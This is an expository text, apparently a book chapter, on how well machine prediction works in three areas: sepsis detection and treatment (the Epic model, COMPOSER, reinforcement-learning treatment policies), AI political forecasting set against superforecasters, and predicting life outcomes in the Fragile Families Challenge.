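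Hospitals want to know which patients have sepsis or will soon develop it, and doctors must then choose how much fluid and which drugs to give. They usually find out within days whether a warning was right, but they can never be sure that a treatment was the best one.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells software for medical records, released a sepsis warning program in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The program gives every patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, their figures work out as follows:

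| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the disease. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. By the threshold rule, those examinations are still worthwhile if a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible for sepsis. However, doctors had already spotted many of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the program flagged. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, so the program flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up.

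Epic had reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83, much better than Michigan's 0.63. AUC, the usual measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

Karandeep Singh, who led the study, explains why the tool was less accurate than Epic claimed in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic took its labels from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The program therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognise, and when. The Michigan team discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

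The Epic model was a penalised logistic regression, not a neural network. It multiplied each item in the record by a weight, added up the results and converted the sum into a risk. But the fault lay in the data, and a neural network trained on the same labels would have had the same fault.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, so it isn't a neural network either. Each hospital can retrain it on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 stays at four health systems. It beat the old version at all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic had changed the model type, the definition of sepsis and the training data together, so the comparison can't show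 which change helped most.

When the team set the alert to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were right. Most were false largely because of the base rate, meaning how common a condition is in the population examined. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 1.8% of the stays analysed involved sepsis. In 1,000 such stays, the alert catches about 11 of the 18 cases, but it also flags 4% of the other 982 stays, producing about 39 false alarms.

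The score needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. The results also exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one.

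### A network that can decline to answer

COMPOSER, a neural network built at the University of California San Diego, estimates every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next 4 to 48 hours (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). Unlike the Epic models, it makes no prediction when an input differs too much from its training examples.

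COMPOSER determines when to abstain using a form of conformal prediction, a method that converts a model's rough confidence into a guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the standard version, which needs a trained network and a calibration set of n fresh cases with known answers.

1. For each calibration case, take 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right answer. This is the case's score, and a high score means a bad mistake.
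2. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new patient, work out the score that each possible answer would have if it were right, and keep every answer whose score is no higher than q.

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and the acceptable error rate is 10%. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the second-highest score, say 0.7. If the network gives a new patient a 5% chance of sepsis, "sepsis" scores 0.95 and drops out, while "no sepsis" scores 0.05 and stays. If the network gives a 40% chance, the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so both answers stay, leaving the case undecided.

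If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 19, the score of the patient's true answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places the score is no higher than q, so the method keeps the true answer at least 90% of the time. This holds however bad the network is, but with a bad network the method more often keeps both answers, which makes it less useful.

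The guarantee holds only on average across all patients. If 7% of patients have sepsis, a program that always answered "no sepsis" would be right 93% of the time, which meets a 90% guarantee while missing every case. The guarantee also fails when new patients differ from the calibration cases.

COMPOSER turns that assumption into a test. It stores two reference sets of past cases, one with sepsis and one without. The first part of the network condenses a new patient's record into a short list of numbers, and the program measures how unusual that list would be in each set:

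p = (reference cases at least as unusual as the new patient) / (all cases in the set)

If a set has 1,000 cases and 30 of them are at least as unusual as the new patient, p is 3%. When p is 5% or less for both sets, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. A separate set for sepsis keeps the many healthy patients from outweighing the few ill ones.

Shashikumar's team trained and tested COMPOSER on the records of 515,720 patients from San Diego and from Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. COMPOSER made no prediction for about 20% of hourly readings from patients without sepsis and 8% of readings from patients with sepsis. In Emory's intensive care units, which the team had kept for testing, it gave 85% fewer false alarms per hour than a plain neural network. However, the paper reports that almost the same share of alarms was correct for both networks, 24.3% and 23.0%,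 which is hard to reconcile with so large a difference in false alarms.

About half of COMPOSER's false alarms concerned patients who did have a serious problem, such as a suspected infection without organ damage, a need for a ventilator, or sepsis that developed after the 48-hour limit.

A patient may be very ill even when COMPOSER abstains because their data are unfamiliar. A nurse who receives no alert can't tell whether COMPOSER calculated a low risk or abstained, and Shashikumar's team acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat indeterminate cases. The test also detects only unfamiliar inputs. If a new drug lowered fever without curing the infection, patients on it might look like familiar healthy ones. In such a concept shift, COMPOSER would give the wrong answer instead of abstaining.

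### Whether the warnings saved lives

In December 2022, two San Diego emergency departments began sending COMPOSER's alerts to nurses. Boussina's team compared the 1,152 sepsis patients seen in the next 145 days with the 5,065 seen in the previous 705. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month, and in more than half of the replies, nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately. Patients whose nurses gave that reply received antibiotics sooner. The share of patients who received the full standard set of early sepsis treatments rose from 48.3% to 53.4%.

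Hospital mortality among patients with sepsis fell from 10.3% to 9.5% with COMPOSER in use, which would be about nine lives saved. The headline result was larger, a fall of 1.9 percentage points or about 22 lives, because it compared the 9.5% with a statistical model's estimate that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER. The model based this estimate on earlier trends and patients' characteristics. It could be right, since the period covered a winter, but its margin of error runs from 9.8% to 13.0%.

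The study was not randomised, and no comparable department went without the alerts at the same time. Only one of the two hospitals had a significant fall in deaths. Staff may also have paid more attention to sepsis because the system was new, an effect that could fade. The team did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

The alerts may also have changed who counted as a sepsis patient. The definition requires a suspected infection, which researchers identify from orders for tests and antibiotics. If alerts led doctors to order these for milder cases, mortality among "sepsis patients" would fall even if the alerts saved no lives. The number of such patients did rise, from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, but their organ damage at the start of sepsis was about the same in both periods, which makes this explanation less likely.

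The study is encouraging because faster antibiotics could plausibly save lives, but it is weak evidence of how many lives the system saved. Boussina's team also cite a randomised trial of a different machine-learning warning system, which found fewer deaths but had only 142 patients.

### Learning treatment from old records

Choosing treatment is a sequence of decisions, as is steering one aircraft away from another. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) models it as a Markov decision process, the kind of model that also underlies ACAS Xu. The paper's program, the AI Clinician, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels.

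The team took the records of 17,083 intensive care stays at one teaching hospital and divided up to 72 hours of each into four-hour blocks. A clustering program sorted the blocks into groups of similar patients, called states. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports 750 states. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments give 25 possible actions. The team estimated from the records how often each action in each state led to each next state. It set a reward of 100 points if the patient survived and a penalty of 100 if not, then calculated the best action in every state to produce a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state.

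The AI Clinician's policy is a table, and the system did not use a deep neural network. The table has 18,750 entries, one for each combination of 750 states and 25 actions. The team trained on four-fifths of the stays, which supply at most about 246,000 blocks, or an average of 13 per entry. Doctors use some doses much more than others, so many entries are based on far fewer blocks.

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the value of each action directly from the patient's measurements. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review, describes a version by Raghu and colleagues with the same two treatments and 25 actions. A network can apply what it learned from one patient to others with similar readings without sorting patients into fixed groups, but it still learns from the same records of what doctors did.

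Komorowski's team tested the AI Clinician on 79,073 stays at 128 other hospitals. They estimated the value of its policy at 84.5 and that of the doctors' actual treatment at 56.9, on the scale from −100 to 100. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to those the AI Clinician recommended. Neither finding shows that following the AI Clinician would have saved lives.

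### Why a treatment policy is hard to test

Nobody can responsibly let an untested program treat patients just to see what happens. Researchers instead estimate from old records how patients would have fared under the new policy, which they call off-policy evaluation. The basic method looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends at every step. It gives each of them a weight to stand in for all the similar patients whom doctors treated differently:

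w = 1 / (P_1 × P_2 × … × P_T)

Here P_t is the probability that doctors choose the recommended action at step t, and T is the number of steps. A patient whose treatment departs from the policy even once gets a weight of zero.

If doctors match the policy half the time at each of ten steps, the chance that they match it at all ten is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024, so only about 10 of 10,000 records count towards the estimate. Each of the 10 stands for 1,024 patients. If two of those 10 patients died, the estimated mortality is 20%, and one more death would make it 30%.

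Real records are no better for evaluating a policy. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, learned a policy for treating sepsis from the same hospital database as Komorowski's team. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received treatment that matched the policy throughout. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging about 15 hours instead of about 52, because a short stay gives treatment fewer chances to depart from the policy.

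One standard estimator rated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, including the doctors' own. The only records that matched this policy came from patients who needed neither treatment, and most of them survived. The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the records contained almost no evidence of what happens without it.

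Gottesman's team also examined the finding that mortality is lowest when doctors' doses match the policy's, which Raghu's team had used as evidence too. They graphed this relationship for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anybody, and both curves looked much like the original. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so low mortality near a policy's recommended dose can simply mean that those patients were less ill.

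The policies were also unstable. When the team repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, so a doctor would be right to hesitate before following their recommendations.

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) leaves out these estimates because a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could score very well. Researchers can detect such errors in a simulated hospital, where they can replay the same patient under another treatment. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag in which two evaluation methods overrated a sepsis policy that then did badly in the simulator.

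One remedy, which Gottesman's team recommend, is to keep the policy close to what doctors already do. If doctors' choices match the policy's 90% of the time at each of ten steps, about 3,500 of 10,000 records follow it throughout, instead of 10. This makes the estimate much more reliable, but a policy so close to current practice can improve on it only a little.

### What more records cannot supply

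Even a very large set of matching records could mislead, because doctors act on things that the records omit. Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but 100 of them look very ill to the doctor at the bedside. Suppose also that a drug cuts deaths among the very ill from 50% to 40% and makes no difference to the others, 10% of whom die. Doctors give it mostly to those who look worst:

| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given it | Deaths |
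|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks very ill | 90 | 36 | 10 | 5 |
| Looks less ill | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| Both groups | 100 | 37 | 100 | 14 |

If the records omit how ill the patients looked, a program trained on them will find 37% mortality with the drug and 14% without it, and will learn to withhold a drug that saves lives. Statisticians call this hidden confounding. Training on two million records with the same omission would produce the same wrong answer with a narrower margin of error. Recording the patients' appearance would solve the problem here, but no statistical test can confirm that the records contain every factor that mattered.

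Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, treat choosing a treatment as a problem of missing data, because records don't show counterfactual outcomes, such as whether an untreated patient would have lived with treatment. Suppose 30% of patients received a drug and 80% of those survived. These survivors make up 24% of all patients. If everyone had received the drug, anywhere from none to all of the other 70% might have survived, so the overall survival rate could be anywhere from 24% to 94%. Data on more patients treated in the same way would not narrow that range, and neither would more computing power.

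Only a different kind of data or an extra assumption can narrow this uncertainty, for doctors as well as for AI. Machine-learning researchers commonly assume that, among patients with similar records, those who got a treatment are like those who did not. Dominitz and Manski doubt that adding more variables makes this assumption true. They also see no sign that current AI will find better assumptions than people do, though they allow that a new kind of AI might.

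A randomised trial avoids much of this problem because it assigns treatments by chance rather than by a doctor's impression. The two groups are then alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. Trials are still imperfect, because some patients drop out or do not receive their assigned treatment. A trial would also need about 12,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%.

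### Advice in the hardest cases

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomised the advice doctors received, but not the treatment of real patients. Its system uses a deep neural network to find past patients similar to a new one. It then uses their records to estimate the risk of death under 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and recommends the combination with the lowest estimated risk.

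The system's recommendations scored better overall than the doctors' actual decisions on the records of 6,928 patients, but the advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems. The scores come from the kind of off-policy evaluation that Gottesman's team criticised, so even the overall advantage is uncertain. Still, the pattern is discouraging, because doctors already have guidelines for simple cases and want help with the complex ones.

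Between October and December 2025, 228 American critical care physicians each chose treatments for up to six complex written cases. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Without advice, the physicians chose a treatment that the experts considered optimal 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation from the system, they did so 56.3% of the time, although the difference could be due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%.

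Physicians who received bad advice often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a slightly different dose, and these choices were optimal much more often than those further from the advice. Some said that the recommendation made them think harder about the patient. But physicians moved towards the exact treatment recommended about as much when it was poor as when it was good. Other physicians saw a list of treatments to avoid and chose optimally only 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw one recommendation.

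The experiment measures how closely physicians agreed with five experts, not how many patients survived. The experts learned partly from trials and partly from patients, without seeing how those patients would have fared under other treatments. If the experts share a mistaken belief about fluids, a physician or program that correctly disagrees with them will get a lower score.

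## Forecasting political and military events

A forecast that a president will lose office by June can be checked in June, so political forecasts are easier to check than the choice of a sepsis treatment. They are harder to check than weather forecasts because coups and invasions are rare and differ from one another.

Until 2025 the best human forecasters were clearly more accurate than any program at predicting political and military events. During 2026 programs built on large language models roughly caught up with them in public competitions. Intelligence agencies are interested in these programs for strategic warning, which means alerting leaders to a danger such as an invasion early enough for them to act.

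### How a language model makes a forecast

Most of these programs, which their developers call bots, combine a general-purpose language model with a search tool and some instructions, rather than containing a network trained on past wars. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs dozens of simple bots to compare different models, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains how they work. Each bot searches the news and gives the model a summary, along with the exact question and the rules for settling it. The model writes down how much time is left, what the outcome will be if nothing changes, one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to happen. The instructions include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model then gives a probability. The bot repeats this five times and submits a combined figure.

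Suppose a model has to estimate the chance that a certain president will lose office unexpectedly in the next three months. If that happens about once every 25 years in similar countries, the base rate for three months is about 1%. The model might start at 1% and raise its estimate to 4% after reading that some army units have stopped obeying orders. Five runs could give 2%, 3%, 4%, 4% and 12%, which have a median (middle value) of 4% and an average of 5%.

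The best systems forecast in several stages. Cassi AI's system led one ranking in July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final figure. Other developers use models from different companies to investigate parts of a question and debate the answer, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

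Forecasting bots can do far more research than people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A person short of time has to guess at many things a bot can look up, including how often similar events happened in the past. But bots still sometimes misapply probability, and some of their forecasts are too confident.

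Developers can also test a bot on old questions, using only news from before the outcome, and see which changes to its instructions would have helped. But the language model's training data may include the outcome, so forecasts of events that have not happened yet are much better evidence of the bot's skill.

### Scoring a probability

If a bot gives an event a 4% chance and the event happens, the bot may have been wrong or merely unlucky. Scores therefore need many forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, used for their test of AI forecasters:

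Brier score = mean of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The score also rewards honesty. If the true probability is q, a forecaster who answers p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right does not depend on the forecaster's answer. The first is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

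For rare events, however, a useless forecaster can get a good score. If an event happens 1% of the time, always answering 1% scores 0.0099 and always answering 0% scores 0.0100, but neither forecaster ever gives a warning. The one who always answers 1% is even perfectly calibrated, because that forecast matches how often the event happens.

Suppose a third forecaster makes 1,000 monthly forecasts about possible crises, ten of which occur. The forecaster says 30% in 20 cases, six of which become crises, and 0.4% in the other 980, four of which become crises. An agency would be very glad to have that list of 20. Yet the forecaster's Brier score is 0.0082, only 0.0017 better than always answering 1%. A difference that small would be easy to miss in an average that also covers hundreds of questions about sport and share prices.

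Metaculus uses a different score to compare bots with people:

score = 100 × ln(p_bot / p_person)

Each p is the probability given to the outcome that happened, and a negative score means the person did better. This score penalises false confidence much more heavily. Suppose a bot gives a coup a 0.1% chance and a person gives it 1%. The bot gains about 0.9 points if there is no coup and loses 230 if there is one.

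Checking calibration directly also takes many cases. A bot that gives ten events a 10% chance each looks perfectly calibrated if exactly one happens, but that result would also occur more than a quarter of the time if each event's true chance were 20%. Bot makers disagree about whether to adjust a model's probabilities afterwards to correct for over- or underconfidence, and a single season of questions provides little evidence to settle the disagreement.

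### How the human lead shrank

The questions in ForecastBench, a test Karger's team created, are about future events, so no model can have been trained on the answers. In July 2024 the team gave 200 questions to 39 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and to 500 members of the public. Language models answered the same questions. The results covered forecasts from a week to six months ahead.

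The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, about the same as the public's median forecast at 0.121. If the superforecasters and the model had been equally good, a gap that large would have occurred less than once in 1,000 tests. The model had seen the crowd's forecasts from forecasting sites. Without those forecasts, the best model scored 0.136.

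Models did especially badly on questions about pairs of events, such as whether share prices will reach a record and whether a recession will begin. To answer these questions, a model must judge how one event affects the chance of another, an ability that matters in a crisis that spreads from country to country.

In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Progress was faster. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked slightly above them on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The statistical test found no significant difference in overall accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters, but this does not show that they are equally accurate.

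AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September, against hundreds of entrants. One man in Texas built the winning bot in under 150 hours. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, luck plays a large part because a cup has only about fifty questions. The human entrants were also not necessarily the world's best. The cup gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which probably helps bots because they can check the news at all hours.

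Metaculus has a stricter comparison in its FutureEval tournaments. It picks the ten bots that do best on one set of questions and compares their combined forecast with that of ten professionals on another set. The professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score in every season so far:

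| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals give the actual outcome a 60% chance, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 49%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%. The summer difference is far from statistically significant, since a gap at least that large would occur about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good.

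The professionals may still be somewhat better. The margin of error for the spring season, which had 99 shared questions, ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

Adding more bots to the team did not help. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, so an agency that averages many forecasts should first check which forecasters are accurate.

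### Old baselines, market prices and short horizons

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the announcement of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench compares the latest AI with human forecasts from July 2024. Because the two sides answered different questions, the Forecasting Research Institute has to make a statistical adjustment, which it accepts becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

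Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone, and that teams do better. This criticism is only partly fair, because Karger's team let them see and discuss one another's forecasts for about half of the nine days. Much of the objection about old forecasts doesn't apply to FutureEval, because its professionals make new forecasts each season. In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead over the bots to support its position. Metaculus later published the spring and summer results, in which most of that lead had disappeared.

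The objection about the questions is harder to answer. Good Judgment argues that clients who pay for forecasts ask about new situations with little data. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, and language models are well suited to looking up past figures and working out a base rate. The prediction-market questions should need more judgement, but they include whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July will be the warmest on record.

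ForecastBench also shows its participants the market's own price for each market question. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar means that the market puts the chance at roughly 36%, so a bot could do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how much the price is worth, on ForecastBench's scale of 0 to 100, where higher is better:

| Forecaster, on market questions | Score |
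|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own simple bots, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same bots, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 forecasters with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw. Some of 527 forecasters will look good by luck, and once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, none did significantly better than the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Other people had singled out both beforehand, and there is fairly good evidence that each, judged on its own, improves on the price.

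The superforecasters also saw the market price, so Cassi's access to it doesn't make the comparison unfair. The reliance on price matters more for anyone who wants a forecast on a question without a market. Without the price, the simple bots were barely better than a coin toss, and nobody has published how much less accurate Cassi's system would be.

Markets can also be wrong in a crisis, when an independent forecast would be most useful. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test of forecasts of American interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. It adds that superforecasters stayed calm after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, while markets overreacted. However, Good Judgment has a product to sell, and a few interest rate decisions are weak evidence about how well AI can forecast wars.

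Most of the evidence also covers short periods. The Metaculus Cup covers events up to four months ahead, and FutureEval's spring questions were all about events before June. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that people probably still forecast better than AI when the events are years away, though good AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this properly.

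Direct comparisons of AI and human forecasts about politics are still small. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts by three AI companies with those of experts and Metaculus users, but experts' forecasts are available for only six events.

### Why strategic warning is harder

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) found that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. The report was a joint study by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, and the security centre of Britain's Alan Turing Institute. It appeared in April 2025, before forecasting bots improved greatly, so its assessment of the technology is out of date, but its reasons mostly still hold because they concern the events and the data.

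Serious crises are rare, and records of them are patchy. Balakrishnan and her co-authors would like data on tens of thousands of conflicts and periods of instability, including what set each one off, but most collections have a few hundred examples at best. The causes also vary between countries. Bread subsidies matter to stability in Egypt, for example, while oil matters more in Nigeria. A language model needs fewer examples because it has been trained on a great deal of historical writing, but nobody can check its probabilities without enough new events. An agency that forecast 50 possible flashpoints every month would make 600 forecasts a year. At a 1% base rate, about six of the forecast events would occur, and several of those might belong to the same regional crisis.

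Some government officials the team interviewed suggested testing models on the attacks on Pearl Harbor and on September 11, 2001, using only what analysts knew beforehand. This could work for a model trained only on data from before the attacks. A modern language model's training data includes hundreds of accounts of both attacks, so it would recognise the clues. The report also mentions a company whose AI reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Judging that success would require knowing how many invasions the system predicted that never happened.

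Combining forecasts can weaken rare warnings. Suppose four bots give an invasion a 3% chance, while a fifth finds that hospitals near the border are collecting blood and estimates 60%. The median is still 3%. Medians improve accuracy on ordinary questions by limiting the effect of badly wrong forecasts, but an agency looking for surprises should find out why one forecaster disagrees.

Adversaries also hide their plans. A government preparing a surprise attack may call its troop movements an exercise and keep its officials' public statements friendly. The news then contains the same signs as in a peaceful year, so a bot that relies on it still gives a low probability of attack. If the government knows that its opponents use such bots, it can plant false stories to mislead them. Few questions in forecasting competitions involve anyone trying to fool the forecaster. For example, nobody gains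 much by misleading a bot about Tesla's quarterly deliveries, and Tesla publishes the true figure soon afterwards.

Secret intelligence can help, but it may not reveal a decision that a leader has not made yet or makes on impulse. Small events can matter too. The Arab Spring, a wave of uprisings that began in 2010, started after a fruit seller in Tunisia set himself on fire. Balakrishnan and her co-authors compare the problem to a forest fire, where one can track the dry wood and predict the fire's path without knowing when someone will strike a match.

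Balakrishnan and her co-authors therefore see more promise in two narrower uses. AI could track signs of rising risk in more places than analysts can, and just after a shock it could set out what might happen next. Both would help most in countries that intelligence agencies rarely watch. The falling price of forecasts makes these uses more practical. Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week to answer a question, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An agency could request forecasts for every country in Africa each morning and have its analysts look into the largest changes. Balakrishnan and her co-authors would treat the results as data for an analyst to compare with other evidence, not as finished intelligence.

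Governments have begun to buy forecasts. Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, though hedge funds are the quickest buyers. A fund can test a forecast by betting on it many times, which is harder for a government that may face a particular crisis only once.

### From a probability to a policy

A warning can also change the event it predicts. Suppose a bot gives an attack a 40% chance, the threatened country sends troops to the border, and the attack never comes. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is worse than the 0.0025 for a rival forecast of 5%, even though the 40% may have been right when the bot gave it and the warning may have prevented a war. A developer who tuned the bot on many such cases would teach it to give lower probabilities in the situations where warnings work.

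Leaders also need to know what their own choices would do. Let p₀ be the chance of an attack if a government does not send troops, and p₁ the chance if it does. If an attack would do L units of harm and sending troops costs R, the government should send them when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > R

An ordinary forecast gives only the overall chance of an attack, which mixes p₀ and p₁. Suppose a bot's forecasts give a 25% chance that the government will send troops and a 9% chance of an attack. Troops might deter the enemy, lowering the chance of an attack from 10% to 6%, or provoke it, raising the chance from 8% to 12%. Sending troops could be the right policy only in the first case, but both cases give an overall chance of 9%, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast would not help the government choose.

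It could ask the bot for p₀ and p₁ separately. These are called conditional forecasts, and AI companies already offer them. The Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025 and found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts still thought in 2026 that AI was behind the top superforecasters on these, and they were preparing a better test.

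Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Governments tend to send troops when they see signs of danger, so attacks may be more common afterwards even if the troops deter some of them. The sepsis records have the same hidden confounding, but a randomised trial is not an option here because no government would decide at random whether to defend a border.

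## Predicting individual lives and identifying suspected militants

Governments also want predictions about individuals, such as which child will fall behind at school or which phone belongs to a courier for al-Qaeda. Researchers can check the prediction about the child by waiting a few years, but an intelligence agency may never find out whether the phone's owner was a courier, even after acting on the prediction.

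### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the parents, the children and their teachers, and visited the homes. In 2017 the researchers used data on the children at age 15, which nobody outside the study had seen, for an open competition called the Fragile Families Challenge. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the competition.

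Each team received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. For half of the families it also received six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's school grades
- the child's perseverance, or "grit"
- the household's material hardship
- whether the household had been evicted
- whether the child's main carer had lost a job
- whether that carer had taken part in job training

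The teams had to predict the same outcomes for the other families. The organisers scored the 160 submissions with

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from always predicting the average)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and a set no more accurate than guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best scores on families the teams had never seen were 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.19, the typical error in predicting a child's grades is only about 10% smaller than the error from predicting the average for every child.

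Eviction was especially hard to predict. Only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*. Predicting a 6% chance for every family gives a Brier score of 0.0564, and a model with an R² of 0.05 lowers that to about 0.0536. The errors were large for the families who were evicted and small for the rest.

The organisers also fitted an ordinary regression with just four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the same outcome, or a similar measure, at age nine. This model did only slightly worse than the best submissions and better than many others.

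The best submissions often used complex methods, though not necessarily neural networks. *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* used random forests, among other standard methods. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The submissions' predictions were much closer to one another than to the true outcomes, so the choice of method made little difference.

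### Chance, missing information or too few cases

Sara McLanahan, who led the study, offered two explanations in an announcement by Princeton SPIA (2020): either luck plays a major role in people's lives, or social scientists are missing important variables. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, consider a third explanation, that 4,242 families are too few for 12,942 variables. They also warn against generalising from poor urban families and from adolescence, an unsettled time of life. Another study, of people in their forties, predicted hourly wages with an R² of 0.53.

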